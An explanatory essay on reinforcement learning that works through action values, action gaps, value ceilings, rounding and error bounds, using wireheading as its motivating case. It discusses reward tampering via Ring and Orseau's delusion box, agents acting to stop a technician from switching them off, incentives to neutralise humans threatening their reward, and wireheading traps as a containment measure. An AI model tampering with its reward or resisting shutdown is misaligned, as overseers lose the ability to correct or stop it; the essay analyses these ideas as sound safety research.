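# What a reinforcement learning agent does when every action looks equally rewarding

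## Why would anyone expect an agent at maximum reward to stop acting?

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error. An agent here is any program that makes a series of decisions, and it learns from a number, called the reward, that it receives after each one. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL*, an introduction for newcomers, presents the field as a formal version of the everyday idea that rewarding or punishing an agent's behaviour makes the agent more likely to repeat or drop it.

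Many reinforcement learning agents are value-based. They estimate how much reward each available action will bring in the long run and take the action with the highest estimate, so the estimates guide the choice only if they differ. If an agent got control of its own reward signal and fixed it at the maximum, every action might look equally good, and some writers on AI risk have supposed that the agent would then stop acting. Whether it would stop depends on how it scores actions and chooses among them.

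### Rewards, values and gaps

At each time step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a next state $s'$. For example, a warehouse robot might have one state, standing at a shelf, and two actions. Carrying a box earns a reward of 1. Waiting earns 0.2, because a passing worker sometimes does the job and the robot gets part of the credit. Either way, the robot is back at the shelf one step later. Realistic problems have many states, and an action can lead to any of several next states, with probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$.

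The agent's objective is a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if two steps later. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. If no reward can exceed 1, discounting also keeps the return from exceeding $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for the robot. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, multiply the return by $1-\gamma$ so that values run from 0 to 1, and note that the assumption of bounded rewards is ubiquitous in the field.

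An action value, or Q-value, is the return the agent can expect if it takes a given action now and behaves optimally afterwards. The textbook section *Value of an Optimal Policy* gives the standard formulas:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\big(R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\big), \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

The robot does best by carrying boxes forever, so $V^* = 10$. Carrying is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$ and waiting is worth $0.2 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.2$. These values are close because the value of waiting assumes that the robot waits once and then goes back to carrying.

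The greedy policy always takes the action with the highest value, $\pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$. The action gap is the difference between the best action's value and the runner-up's, here 0.8. *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022) defines it slightly differently, as the difference between the optimal action's value and those of the suboptimal actions. A learning agent has only estimates of these values, so its learned gap can differ from the true gap. If the robot's estimates were 9.7 for carrying and 9.5 for waiting, its learned gap would be 0.2 instead of 0.8, but it would still carry. If they were 9.4 for carrying and 9.6 for waiting, it would wrongly wait. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) introduced learning rules designed to enlarge the gap and reported from its experiments that the gap "plays a central role" in how well greedy policies perform when the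 values are approximate.

### The delusion box

Wireheading is the usual way for an agent's reward to get stuck at the maximum. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, defines it as stimulating an agent's reward mechanism directly instead of achieving the agent's goals in the world. The word comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains could press a button to trigger their own pleasure centres. Some pressed it until they died of hunger or thirst. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes a milder, related behaviour, in which language models inflated the grades they gave themselves when those grades set their reward.

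Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) formalised the idea. It used idealised agents patterned on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its history and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run such an agent, but studying one can show what reward maximisation implies when the agent isn't limited by a lack of intelligence.

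In this setup, a "delusion box" sits between the agent and the world and can alter everything the agent observes before the observation arrives. Each action combines a program for the box to run with an ordinary action on the world behind the box (the "inner environment"). At first, the box passes observations through unchanged. The reward, a number between 0 and 1, is part of the observation, so the agent can install a program that overwrites it with 1 at every step.

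Ring and Orseau show when it will. Let $P$ be the probability the agent assigns to the box being there, and $\bar r$ the reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth more than $P \times 1$. Leaving it alone is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$, a figure that generously assumes full reward if no box exists. So the agent uses the box at the latest when

$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

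An agent earning 0.5 honestly will switch by the time it is two-thirds sure the box works, and one earning 0.9 will switch by the time it is about 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough for $P$ to rise as high as necessary.

Ring and Orseau ran the same argument for an agent that pursues a fixed goal and for one that tries to predict its inputs, and both use the box too. (An agent that seeks knowledge does not, because it would learn nothing from a box it programmed itself.) But the goal-seeker and the predictor have to replace their view of the world with a made-up one, so they no longer observe the real one. The reinforcement learner only has to change the reward. It can still receive all its other information, and Ring and Orseau note that, unlike a human drug user, it does not lose its capacity to reason. It also still has to supply the second part of its action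 at every step, and their argument does not establish what it will do in the world.

### The case for idleness, and the reply

In *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, a user of LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is often discussed, asked why a superintelligent agent built to make paperclips would bother converting the world into paperclips when it could increase its reward number directly. The user expected the most common failure of advanced AI to be that it would "brick" itself, so that it no longer responded to commands and lost interest in everything else.

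The argument is most explicit in a 2022 exchange in the *Half-baked AI safety ideas thread* on the same forum. One participant proposed "wireheading traps", which give an AI a source of enormous reward that it can reach only once it becomes dangerously capable, so that gaining the capability effectively switches it off. A commenter gave the example of an AI that collects stamps or builds paperclips and has its reward tracked on a deliberately insecure machine nearby. When the AI becomes clever enough, it sets its reward to infinity and tampers with a clock register so that, by its own reckoning, infinite time has already passed. The commenter concluded, "Since no action it can take beats infinite reward it does nothing more," and compared the result to a heroin overdose.

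The warehouse robot illustrates this with a bounded reward instead of an infinite one. Suppose it has rewired its reward signal to read 1 whatever it does. Carrying and waiting are then each worth $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$. Both values are at the maximum, a condition called saturation, so the gap of 0.8 between them has disappeared.

Another participant in the *Half-baked AI safety ideas thread* replied that an AI optimising for long-term reward would have an incentive to neutralise anything that threatened its supply, including humans. This is an objection to the claim that all actions are equally good. Suppose a technician has a one-in-ten chance of switching the robot off for good whenever it waits, and no chance if it keeps the door shut. Keeping the door shut is worth 10. Waiting once is worth $1 + 0.9 \times (0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0) = 9.1$. The two actions now differ in value by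 0.9, slightly more than the gap that originally made the robot carry boxes.

Ring and Orseau had reached a similar conclusion by letting the environment overwrite the agent's code. In their example, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that sets the box to output 0. The optimal agent keeps the box at 1 while its own code is intact, so it maximises reward by keeping its code intact, and it behaves like an agent whose only task is to survive. Ring and Orseau mostly present these results as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems, and the example is a special case, but the same reasoning seems to apply to any agent that counts future reward and can lose it.

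Some defenders of the idleness view accept this. *Wireheading as containment*, a later forum post that proposes wireheading as a safety mechanism, concedes that on present hardware a system stuck in a high-reward loop "still has every reason to self-preserve". The poster suggests a machine that cannot represent a next moment, and so cannot plan to protect one, but does not know how to build it. The person who proposed wireheading traps had suggested a more modest solution, a myopic agent that gives the future no weight. This works in the toy case. At $\gamma = 0$ the robot loses nothing from the technician's visit, and keeping the door shut and waiting are both worth exactly 1.

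### Indifference is not inaction

Even if the premise of the idleness argument is true, it does not follow that the agent does nothing. The premise is that the reward is fixed, nothing threatens it (or the agent is too short-sighted for threats to matter), and every action has the same value.

When all the values are equal, the agent is indifferent, meaning that the values give it no reason to choose one action over another. The greedy rule picks one of the highest-valued actions, which in this case could be any action. *Optimal Value Functions*, a set of notes on the standard theory, gives the general principle that a policy is optimal if it puts probability only on maximising actions. A saturated robot is therefore optimal whether it waits forever, carries boxes all day, or drives into the wall every third step, provided that hitting the wall cannot reduce its reward.

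The argument that no action can beat infinite reward wrongly assumes that an agent does nothing unless some action is worth more. The theory doesn't make inactivity the default. If waiting is possible, it is one of the actions, and under saturation it has the same value as the others. If waiting isn't possible, the agent has to output something else. Equal values lead to idleness only with a further premise, such as a penalty for acting that remains after the agent tampers with its reward, or a tie-breaking rule that favours rest. The formal papers don't supply one. Ring and Orseau break ties lexicographically, by a fixed ordering of the actions, and Cohen and Hutter break them arbitrarily.

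I suspect the intuition comes from animals, which rest when they have had enough because moving costs them something.

 The rats with electrodes fit that picture badly, since they kept pressing. Descriptions of the wireheaded machine are just as mixed. The same LessWrong user who expected the AI to brick itself also described it as "manually incrementing the reward number in a loop", which is activity of a kind. "Idle" covers at least four different behaviours:

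- The agent picks an action that does nothing, again and again. This is the only outcome that matches the word, and it requires such an action to exist and something to favour it.
- It repeats one action that does have effects. The robot might carry boxes until the shelf is empty and then go on making the motions.
- It acts at random, with a fresh draw among equally good actions at every step. A robot doing this would look broken, and it would stay busy.
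- It drifts. The robot carries for an hour, waits for a day, then carries again, because small changes in its estimates keep putting a different action on top. Over a short period an observer could easily mistake this for repetition, or for rest.

The difference matters most to anyone who wants to use wireheading as an off switch. The *Half-baked AI safety ideas thread* proposes a wireheading trap, but such a trap makes a capable system safe only if the system then does nothing or happens to repeat something harmless. *Wireheading as containment* suggests testing whether a contained system stops responding to a sequence of inputs. A machine that repeats one action whatever it observes would pass this test while still acting on the world.

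## When do the differences between action values vanish?

The robot that rewired its reward signal became indifferent between carrying and waiting because both were worth exactly 10. Two actions can tie like this because they really are equally good, or they can tie only in the agent's estimates because its stored values cannot represent the difference. A small risk or a single missed reward is enough to break a real tie. Ties in the estimates can hide much larger differences, including some that determine most of the agent's return.

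### A reward that never changes

Suppose every action, in every state the agent can reach, earns the same reward $r$. Whatever the agent does, its return is

$$G = r + \gamma r + \gamma^2 r + \dots$$

Multiplying by $\gamma$ gives the same series without its first term, so $G - \gamma G = r$ and $G = r/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a more typical setting than the robot's 0.9, a constant reward of 1 gives a return of 100. The sum doesn't depend on the agent's choices, so every action in every state is worth 100 and every true gap is zero.

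A value of 100 everywhere also satisfies the standard formula for action values. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) notes that this formula has only one solution. No other set of values could therefore be correct.

The differences can vanish even if $r$ is not the maximum reward. If a broken sensor always gave a reward of 0, every action would be worth 0, and the agent would be just as indifferent. But below the maximum, two quite different courses of action can also tie by coincidence, because an action that loses reward now can make up for it later. Lost reward can't be made up at the maximum, so an action is worth 100 only if it gives a reward of 1 now and is certain to lead to a state from which the agent can keep getting 1 at every step.

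That condition can hold even when some later actions are harmful. Suppose the robot can roll to the top of a staircase, and rolling one step further would wreck it. Rolling to the top is still worth 100, the same as staying at the shelf, because the robot can stop there. At the shelf the robot is indifferent, but at the top of the stairs it very strongly prefers not to roll forward. A wireheaded agent could likewise have zero gaps in most states and large gaps in a few. It would be indifferent everywhere only if no reachable state contained a harmful action.

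### How little it takes to break the tie

Suppose an agent's reward is stuck at 1, except that one action jogs the wire and earns 0 for a single step before the reward returns to 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, that action is worth $0 + 0.99 \times 100 = 99$ and every other action is worth 100, so the gap is 1. Later rewards are the same whichever action the agent takes, so the gap equals the difference in immediate reward, whatever the discount factor.

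A permanent loss works differently. van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a terminal state, one that ends the agent's interaction with its environment, as a state that leads only to itself and pays 0. Its value is therefore 0. An action that pays 1 now but has a 1% chance of leading to such a state is worth

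$$1 + 0.99 \times (0.99 \times 100 + 0.01 \times 0) = 99.01$$

The gap is 0.99, so a 1% chance of losing everything costs about as much as the certain loss of one reward. More generally, if an action carries a probability $p$ of ending the reward for good and the alternative carries none, the gap is $\gamma p r/(1-\gamma)$. This grows quickly as the agent gives more weight to the future:

| Discount factor | Value of a constant reward of 1 | Gap from missing one reward | Gap from a 1% chance of losing all later reward |
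|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1 | 9.99 |

The top row describes the myopic agent from the wireheading-trap proposal, which has no reason to avoid a later shutdown. It still avoids actions that would lose it the current reward, so even a myopic agent is fully indifferent only if none of its actions would immediately disturb the reward signal.

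These gaps, like the robot's, measure the loss from taking the worse action once and acting optimally afterwards. *Increasing the Action Gap* criticises this feature of optimal values as an inconsistency. An agent that took the 1% risk at every step would have a return of only $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.99)$, or about 50, which is half the optimal return, even though the gap is less than 1% of the optimal return.

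If an action can end the stream of rewards, the level of the reward also matters. When the reward is stuck at 0, ending it makes no difference, so all actions remain equally valuable. When it is stuck at $-1$, every safe action is worth $-100$ and an action with a 1% chance of ending everything is worth $-99.01$, so the agent prefers the risky action. For the same reason, *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) rescales rewards to make training more stable but does not centre them around zero, because shifting all rewards can change the optimal policy in tasks that can end.

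A small gap between action values may still matter when the values themselves are large, such as a gap of 1 between values near 100. Van Seijen and colleagues tested a similar case on a chain of 50 states with a terminal state at each end, where the agent moved left or right and earned reward only on reaching an end. They used a simple linear estimate of the values and updated it for all states and actions in repeated sweeps. In one variation, they added rewards that raised every action value by 100, which kept the gaps the same in absolute size but made them much smaller relative to the values. In another, they multiplied the rewards by 100, which made the gaps 100 times larger. Neither change had a significant effect on performance, so a high common value did not hide the differences between actions in this setting. A deep network that learns from a stream of its own experience might behave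 differently.

### A ceiling on the estimates

A value-based agent usually learns by moving each estimate of an action's value towards a target, which is the reward it has just received plus its own discounted estimate of the next state's value. This is called bootstrapping. Engineers often cap the targets, partly to keep the estimates from exceeding what the agent could earn. If the cap is lower than the true values of several actions, it pushes their estimates towards the same number and hides the real differences between them.

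Suppose targets are capped at 10, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the estimate for the next state is already 10. The next state contributes 9.9 to the target, so every reward of 0.1 or more produces a target of 10. A reward of 1, for example, would bring the target to 10.9, which the cap cuts to 10. Earning 0.1 at every step has a true value of 10 and earning 1 at every step has a true value of 100, but the capped estimate is 10 for both.

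In general, a ceiling of $C$ hides all differences between rewards above $C(1-\gamma)$ once the next state's estimate has reached the ceiling. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $C = 10$ the threshold is 1, the highest reward available, so the ceiling does no harm. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 without raising the ceiling causes the problem, because it lowers the threshold to 0.1. An agent that earns 0.2 per step without tampering with its reward then has estimates at the ceiling and the same ties among its better actions as a wireheaded agent.

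A ceiling shrinks the gap caused by a missed reward, but it can completely hide the gap caused by a future shutdown. An action that misses one reward has a target of 9.9, so its gap is 0.1 instead of 1. Suppose another action guarantees that the agent will be switched off after eleven more rewards of 1. Its true value is about 10.5, compared with 100 for never being switched off, so the true gap is about 89.5. Under the ceiling, both values are 10 and the gap is zero. A gap appears only when ten rewards are left and the value falls to 9.56. The robot in the earlier example had a good reason to keep the door shut against the technician, but with capped estimates it would have no reason to do so until the technician was about ten steps from the switch, and by then it might be too late to close the door.

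#### How C51 handles returns above its range

The best-known agent with a built-in ceiling is C51, introduced by Bellemare and colleagues. For each action, it learns a probability distribution over 51 possible returns, called atoms, rather than only the average return. The atoms run from $-10$ to 10 in steps of 0.4. To update the distribution, C51 multiplies each atom for the next state by $\gamma$ and adds the reward. It moves any result outside the range to the nearest end, then splits each result's probability between the two nearest atoms. Apart from occasional random moves, it chooses the action with the highest average return.

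The earlier arithmetic still applies when all the probability for the next state is on the top atom, 10. A reward of 1 gives 10.9, which is clipped to 10, and a reward of 0.1 gives exactly 10. A reward of 0 gives 9.9, a quarter of the way from 10 down to the next atom at 9.6, so the lower atom gets 25% of the probability and the average is 9.9.

Bellemare and colleagues describe the limited range as a way of "treating all extremal returns" above the maximum as equivalent. They chose 10 as the maximum after preliminary runs on five training games, so it reflects what worked in training rather than the size of the returns possible in the games.

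C51 played well despite the ceiling. Across 57 Atari games, its mean score was 701% of the human baseline, compared with 228% for the deep Q-network (DQN), an earlier agent whose neural network outputs a single value for each action. But when Bellemare and colleagues put a similar limit on DQN's values, they were surprised that performance fell significantly in most games.

They don't explain the difference, but one possible explanation is that the limit applies to different quantities in the two agents. Suppose the agent can move to a safe state worth 10 or to a risky one. In the risky state it collects a reward of 1, and then the episode ends with probability 0.01. With a limit of 10, the return from the risky state is 10 with probability 0.99 and 1 with probability 0.01, an average of 9.91.

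DQN keeps only the average return. Its target is $1 + 0.99 \times 9.91 = 10.81$ for moving to the risky state and 10.9 for moving to the safe one. The limit cuts both to 10, so the difference is gone after one step. C51 applies the limit to each possible return separately. The good outcome stays at 10 and the bad one becomes $1 + 0.99 \times 1 = 1.99$. The average is 9.92, so moving to the risky state is still 0.08 worse than moving to the safe one. C51 preserves this difference for longer than DQN does, but not indefinitely, because the return before a shutdown about eleven rewards away is also cut to 10.

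A snapshot of C51 playing Space Invaders shows this kind of pattern. Three actions led the agent to fire its laser too early and eventually lose, and C51 assigned them a substantial probability of a return of 0. Its distributions for the safe actions were similar, with moving left slightly ahead. Bellemare and colleagues don't attribute this similarity to the ceiling, and the safe actions may have been about equally good.

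#### Other ways of limiting the values

*Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) still uses the C51-style limit, applying it to targets that add up several actual rewards before turning to an estimate. With longer sums, the ceiling can hide more differences between actions. Suppose the target adds five rewards, the first of which is 0 and the other four 1, and the estimate is at a ceiling of 10. After discounting, the rewards contribute 3.9 and the estimate contributes 9.5, and the ceiling reduces the total from 13.4 to 10. The missed reward now creates no gap, although it created a gap of 0.1 when the target contained only one reward.

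Whether the differences vanish also depends on where in the calculation the limit applies. *B3C* (2025), a method for training several agents from a fixed set of recorded data, limits the next state's estimate to the highest return in the data and adds the current reward afterwards. If two actions earn rewards of 0.1 and 1 and both lead to states at the limit, their targets still differ by 0.9. But the method loses differences in future rewards above the limit. With a limit of 10, next states worth 50 and 100 both count as 10.

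Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by shrinking the rewards until the returns fit under the ceiling. Their agent tracks the highest return so far and divides each reward by at least the ratio of that return to the ceiling. If the highest return were 100 and the ceiling 10, rewards would shrink at least tenfold. Missing a reward of 1 would then lower the return by at most 0.1, but the ceiling would no longer force good and bad actions to the same value. The method keeps the order of the actions but narrows the gaps between their values.

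When the critic divides its range into a fixed number of bins, a very high ceiling makes each bin so wide that small differences between action values blur. A range that is too narrow, however, cuts off high returns. Chang, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a critic that spreads each target over the bins as a bell curve and computes the value as a weighted average. Their baseline used 128 bins from $-100$ to 100, so each bin was about 1.6 wide, more than the gap of 1 that a missed reward creates. The weighted average can still express differences smaller than a bin, so wide bins make a gap harder to learn but don't erase it.

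Chang and colleagues let the agent learn the ends of the range during training. On most of the 11 simulated control tasks, this roughly matched the fixed range, and on several it did clearly better, most notably those with a humanoid body. They hypothesize that the narrower bins helped the critic detect subtle differences in return. When they removed the penalty that kept the range narrow, the range grew enormously and training diverged. If the range keeps growing, all the targets eventually fall into a single bin, and the critic can then fit its training data perfectly while giving every action the same distribution.

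### Rounding

Even without a ceiling, action values can tie because computers store numbers with limited precision. The usual 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits, so neighbouring numbers lie further apart as they get larger. Near 100 the spacing is $2^{-17}$, about 0.0000076. If an action's true value is below 100 by less than half that spacing, it rounds to exactly 100 and ties with an action worth 100. At $\gamma = 0.999$, where constant reward is worth 1,000, the spacing just below that value is eight times larger.

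A risk has to be very small to change an action's value by less than these amounts. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a one-off probability $p$ of losing all later reward lowers the value by $99p$, so $p$ has to be smaller than about one in 26 million before the difference rounds away. At lower precision, much larger risks round away. Many machine learning systems use 16-bit formats to save memory and time, including bfloat16, which covers almost the same range as the 32-bit format but with far fewer digits.

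| Number format | Spacing near 100 | Largest one-off risk of permanent loss that rounds away |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.0000076 | about 1 in 26 million |
| 16-bit, standard | 0.0625 | about 1 in 3,200 |
| 16-bit, bfloat16 | 0.5 | about 1 in 400 |

Rounding also limits how far ahead a loss can affect the stored values. A shutdown that is certain to happen $k$ steps from now lowers an action's value by $100 \times 0.99^k$. When $k$ exceeds about 1,700, that is less than half the 32-bit spacing, so the stored value is the same whether the agent is switched off then or never. A robot that acts ten times a second takes 1,700 steps in under three minutes. Most of this effect comes from discounting, which has already reduced the true gap to less than 0.000004 before rounding removes the rest.

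An agent can also store values on a scale that shrinks the differences between high values. Van Seijen and colleagues propose learning the logarithm of the values, to make the gaps between actions more even across states when rewards are rare and the discount factor is low. In the simplest form of their scale, the difference between 1 and 2 is about 0.69, but the difference between 99 and 100 is only about 0.01. A saturated agent's values are all high, so this scale makes the differences between them small.

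All of these ties depend on the estimates reaching their calculated values, which may never happen in a learning agent. A network's errors are usually much larger than 0.0000076 and differ between actions. In C51, the softmax that turns the network's outputs into probabilities also always gives the lower atoms some probability. Before rounding, the average return therefore stays just under 10, by an amount that can differ between actions even when their targets are identical.

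## How much do estimation errors matter when the action gap is tiny?

A learning agent's estimates are always somewhat wrong, and a small error can reverse the order of two actions whose values are close. But when the values are close, the agent loses little reward by choosing the worse action. In *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014), Farahmand, Precup and colleagues describe how mistakes become less likely but more harmful as the gap grows. Several theorems use this trade-off to bound how much reward an agent can lose.

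### How large an error can change the choice

Suppose every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. At worst, the better action's estimate is too low by $\varepsilon$ and the other's is too high by $\varepsilon$, so the errors can close a gap of at most $2\varepsilon$. If the gap is larger, the greedy policy still picks the better action.

The warehouse robot's original action gap was 0.8, so errors of up to 0.3 in each value estimate cannot change its choice to carry, but errors of up to 0.5 can. When errors of up to $\varepsilon$ do change the choice, the gap was at most $2\varepsilon$, so that one choice loses at most $2\varepsilon$ in value.

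Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, applies the same margin to agents whose networks estimate the values of states instead of actions. Such an agent uses a model to predict where each action leads, then scores the action by its predicted reward plus the discounted value of the predicted state. Two things can disturb the scores. The model can be wrong, and the network that chooses actions keeps changing during training while a frozen copy supplies the learning targets. Kolomeytsev combines them into one error,

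$$\Lambda = \gamma\delta + \eta$$

where $\delta$ limits how far the live network has moved from the frozen copy and $\eta$ limits the error in the score. The live network can choose a worse action, as judged by the frozen copy's values, only where the gap is at most $2\Lambda$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.02$, that means gaps up to about 0.14. A state in which the actions tie stays inside the margin however small $\Lambda$ becomes.

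### The worst case

An agent makes many choices, and the losses add up. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, asked whether small errors could lead to arbitrarily bad performance once an approximation replaced an exact table of values. Their proof is short. Let $L$ be the largest loss in any state, meaning the largest shortfall from the optimal return. In that state, the agent loses at most $2\varepsilon$ through its immediate choice and then moves to a state where it loses at most $L$, discounted by $\gamma$. So $L \le 2\varepsilon + \gamma L$, which gives

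$$L \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

If the errors are in state values instead of action values, the bound is $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves the same inequality for agents that judge uncertain outcomes by a measure of risk as well as by their average.

The bound is loose in most problems, but small errors can greatly reduce the return. With a reward fixed at 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the optimal return is 100. Taking a 1% risk of permanently losing the reward at every step halves that return, although the action gap is only 0.99. A greedy agent will take this risk if it underestimates the safe action's value by 0.5 and overestimates the risky one's by 0.5, which are errors of about half a percent. For errors of this size, the bound allows a loss of up to 100, the entire optimal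 return.

More training does not always help. Kolomeytsev constructs a three-step task with two actions where the only error is that the rewards in the agent's model are off by $\eta$ in one state. However long the agent trains, its loss never falls below a bound that can be made arbitrarily close to $2\gamma\eta$.

### When small gaps are rare

An agent loses $2\varepsilon$ at every step only if the action gap is almost exactly $2\varepsilon$ in every state it visits. Practitioners had noticed that agents often performed nearly optimally while their value estimates were still far off, and Farahmand tried to explain why in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2011).

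Farahmand's example is a walk along a chain of 500 states with $\gamma = 0.95$. The algorithm starts with a guess at the action values and repeatedly applies the standard formula to improve it. Over $k$ rounds, the largest error shrank roughly as $\gamma^k$, but the loss from acting on the estimates shrank roughly as $\gamma^{1.85k}$. By the time the error had fallen to a tenth of its starting size, the loss was about a seventieth of what it had been at the start.

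The explanation depends on how often small gaps occur. Let $g(X)$ be the gap in a state $X$ drawn with the frequency at which the optimal policy visits it in the long run. Farahmand assumes that there are constants $c_g > 0$ and $\zeta \ge 0$ such that, for every $t > 0$,

$$P\big(0 < g(X) \le t\big) \le c_g\, t^{\zeta}$$

Under this condition, called action-gap regularity, a larger $\zeta$ means small gaps are rarer. If $\zeta = 1$, halving $t$ halves the maximum share of states with gaps below it, and if $\zeta = 2$, it cuts that maximum to a quarter. With $\zeta = 0$ and $c_g = 1$, the condition always holds, since no probability exceeds 1.

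The loss bound follows from sorting the states by their gaps:

- Where the gap is zero, both actions are equally good and either choice costs nothing.
- Where the gap exceeds $2\varepsilon$, the errors cannot change the choice.
- In the remaining states a mistake costs at most $2\varepsilon$, and these states make up at most $c_g(2\varepsilon)^{\zeta}$ of the total.

The expected loss from one choice is therefore at most $c_g(2\varepsilon)^{1+\zeta}$. For the whole future, Farahmand's theorem gives

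$$\text{Loss} \le C\, c_g\, (2\varepsilon)^{1+\zeta}$$

The factor $C$ accounts for later steps and for the fact that an agent with wrong estimates visits different states from an optimal one. It is never less than $1/(1-\gamma)$. If it equals that minimum and $\zeta$ is 0 with $c_g = 1$, the formula reduces to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, the same figure as Singh and Yee's. The following values assume $\gamma = 0.99$, $c_g = 1$ and $C = 100$:

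| Largest error $\varepsilon$ | Bound with $\zeta = 0$ | Bound with $\zeta = 1$ | Bound with $\zeta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.0008 |

Farahmand also proves a version based on the average error across states instead of the largest. This version is weaker because the average error can be small even when a few states have large errors. With $\zeta = 1$ and a root-mean-square error, the exponent drops from 2 to 4/3.

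#### More actions, and continuous ones

Farahmand's theorem covers only two actions. Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021), in *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to any finite number, for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. In a simulated task with two actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, they varied the number of recorded transitions $n$ from 64 to 512, with 70 repetitions of each setting. The loss fell roughly as $1/n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ guaranteed by earlier theory. Their theorem explains this rate. The estimation error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and they expect an exponent equivalent to $\zeta = 1$ in most tasks with continuous states, so the loss scales with the square of the error. If the number of states is finite, there is a smallest positive gap, and the loss falls exponentially once the estimates are accurate enough to distinguish actions separated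 by that gap.

When actions vary continuously, as a robot's speed does, there is almost never a positive gap, because speeds close to the best one are almost as good. Instead of the gap, Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026), in *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*, use the rate at which value falls away from the best action. They also consider how smoothly the error varies between neighbouring actions, because an error that raises the estimates for all nearby actions by the same amount doesn't change which of them is highest. The loss can again fall as $1/n$, while the estimates improve only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, if value falls off quadratically, the error is smooth enough and few states have a flatter peak.

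### The condition leaves out exact ties

Farahmand's condition applies only to action gaps above zero. If every action ties in every state, there are no positive gaps, so the condition holds for every $\zeta$ and the loss is zero however large the estimation errors are.

As Farahmand and colleagues note in their 2014 paper, every problem satisfies their condition with $\zeta = 0$ and $c_g = 1$. That includes problems with large gaps in every state. Yet in the next sentence they call problems with $\zeta = 0$ "boring" on the grounds that both actions then have the same value almost everywhere. This doesn't follow from their definition, which counts only gaps above zero.

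The remark would make more sense if ties counted as small gaps, as they do in Kolomeytsev's main condition. A positive exponent that holds down to a gap of zero therefore rules out ties. For a fully saturated agent, the exponent is 0 and the bound on the loss from each choice is $2\Lambda$, even though the actual loss is zero. Kolomeytsev also gives an alternative with a separate term for the share of tied states.

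With three or more actions, some can tie for best while others are worse. Hu and colleagues define the margin as the difference in value between the optimal actions and the best non-optimal action, and set it to zero only if all actions are optimal. Suppose the rewired robot can carry, wait or jog the wire, worth 100, 100 and 99. The ordinary action gap is 0, because the top two actions tie, but Hu and colleagues' margin is 1. If the errors stay below 0.5, the robot will never jog the wire. The theorem doesn't determine whether it carries or waits, and Hu and colleagues state that their results hold for any way of breaking ties. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) uses the smallest positive gap in a similar way for problems with more than one optimal policy.

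### A worked example with random errors

The bounds describe the most an agent could lose. A simple example gives the loss it should expect. Suppose one action is better than another by $g$, and each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between the two estimates is then Gaussian too, with mean $g$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. The agent chooses wrongly when that difference is negative, which happens with probability

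$$P(\text{wrong}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A wrong choice costs $g$, so the expected loss is $g$ times this probability.

| Gap | Chance of choosing the worse action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (the actions are equally good) | 0 |
| 0.1σ | 47% | 0.05σ |
| 0.5σ | 36% | 0.18σ |
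| 1.06σ | 23% | 0.24σ |
| 2σ | 7.9% | 0.16σ |
| 4σ | 0.2% | 0.01σ |

The expected loss peaks at about $0.24\sigma$, when the gap is about $1.06\sigma$. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the robot's original gap of 0.8 falls in the bottom row, where the robot almost always carries. A standard deviation of 0.75 would put the same gap close to the peak.

Averaging over many states recovers Farahmand's exponent. If gaps are spread evenly between 0 and some value $G$ much larger than $\sigma$, the average expected loss is about $\sigma^2/(2G)$. Halving the errors therefore cuts the loss to a quarter, which matches the theorem for $\zeta = 1$.

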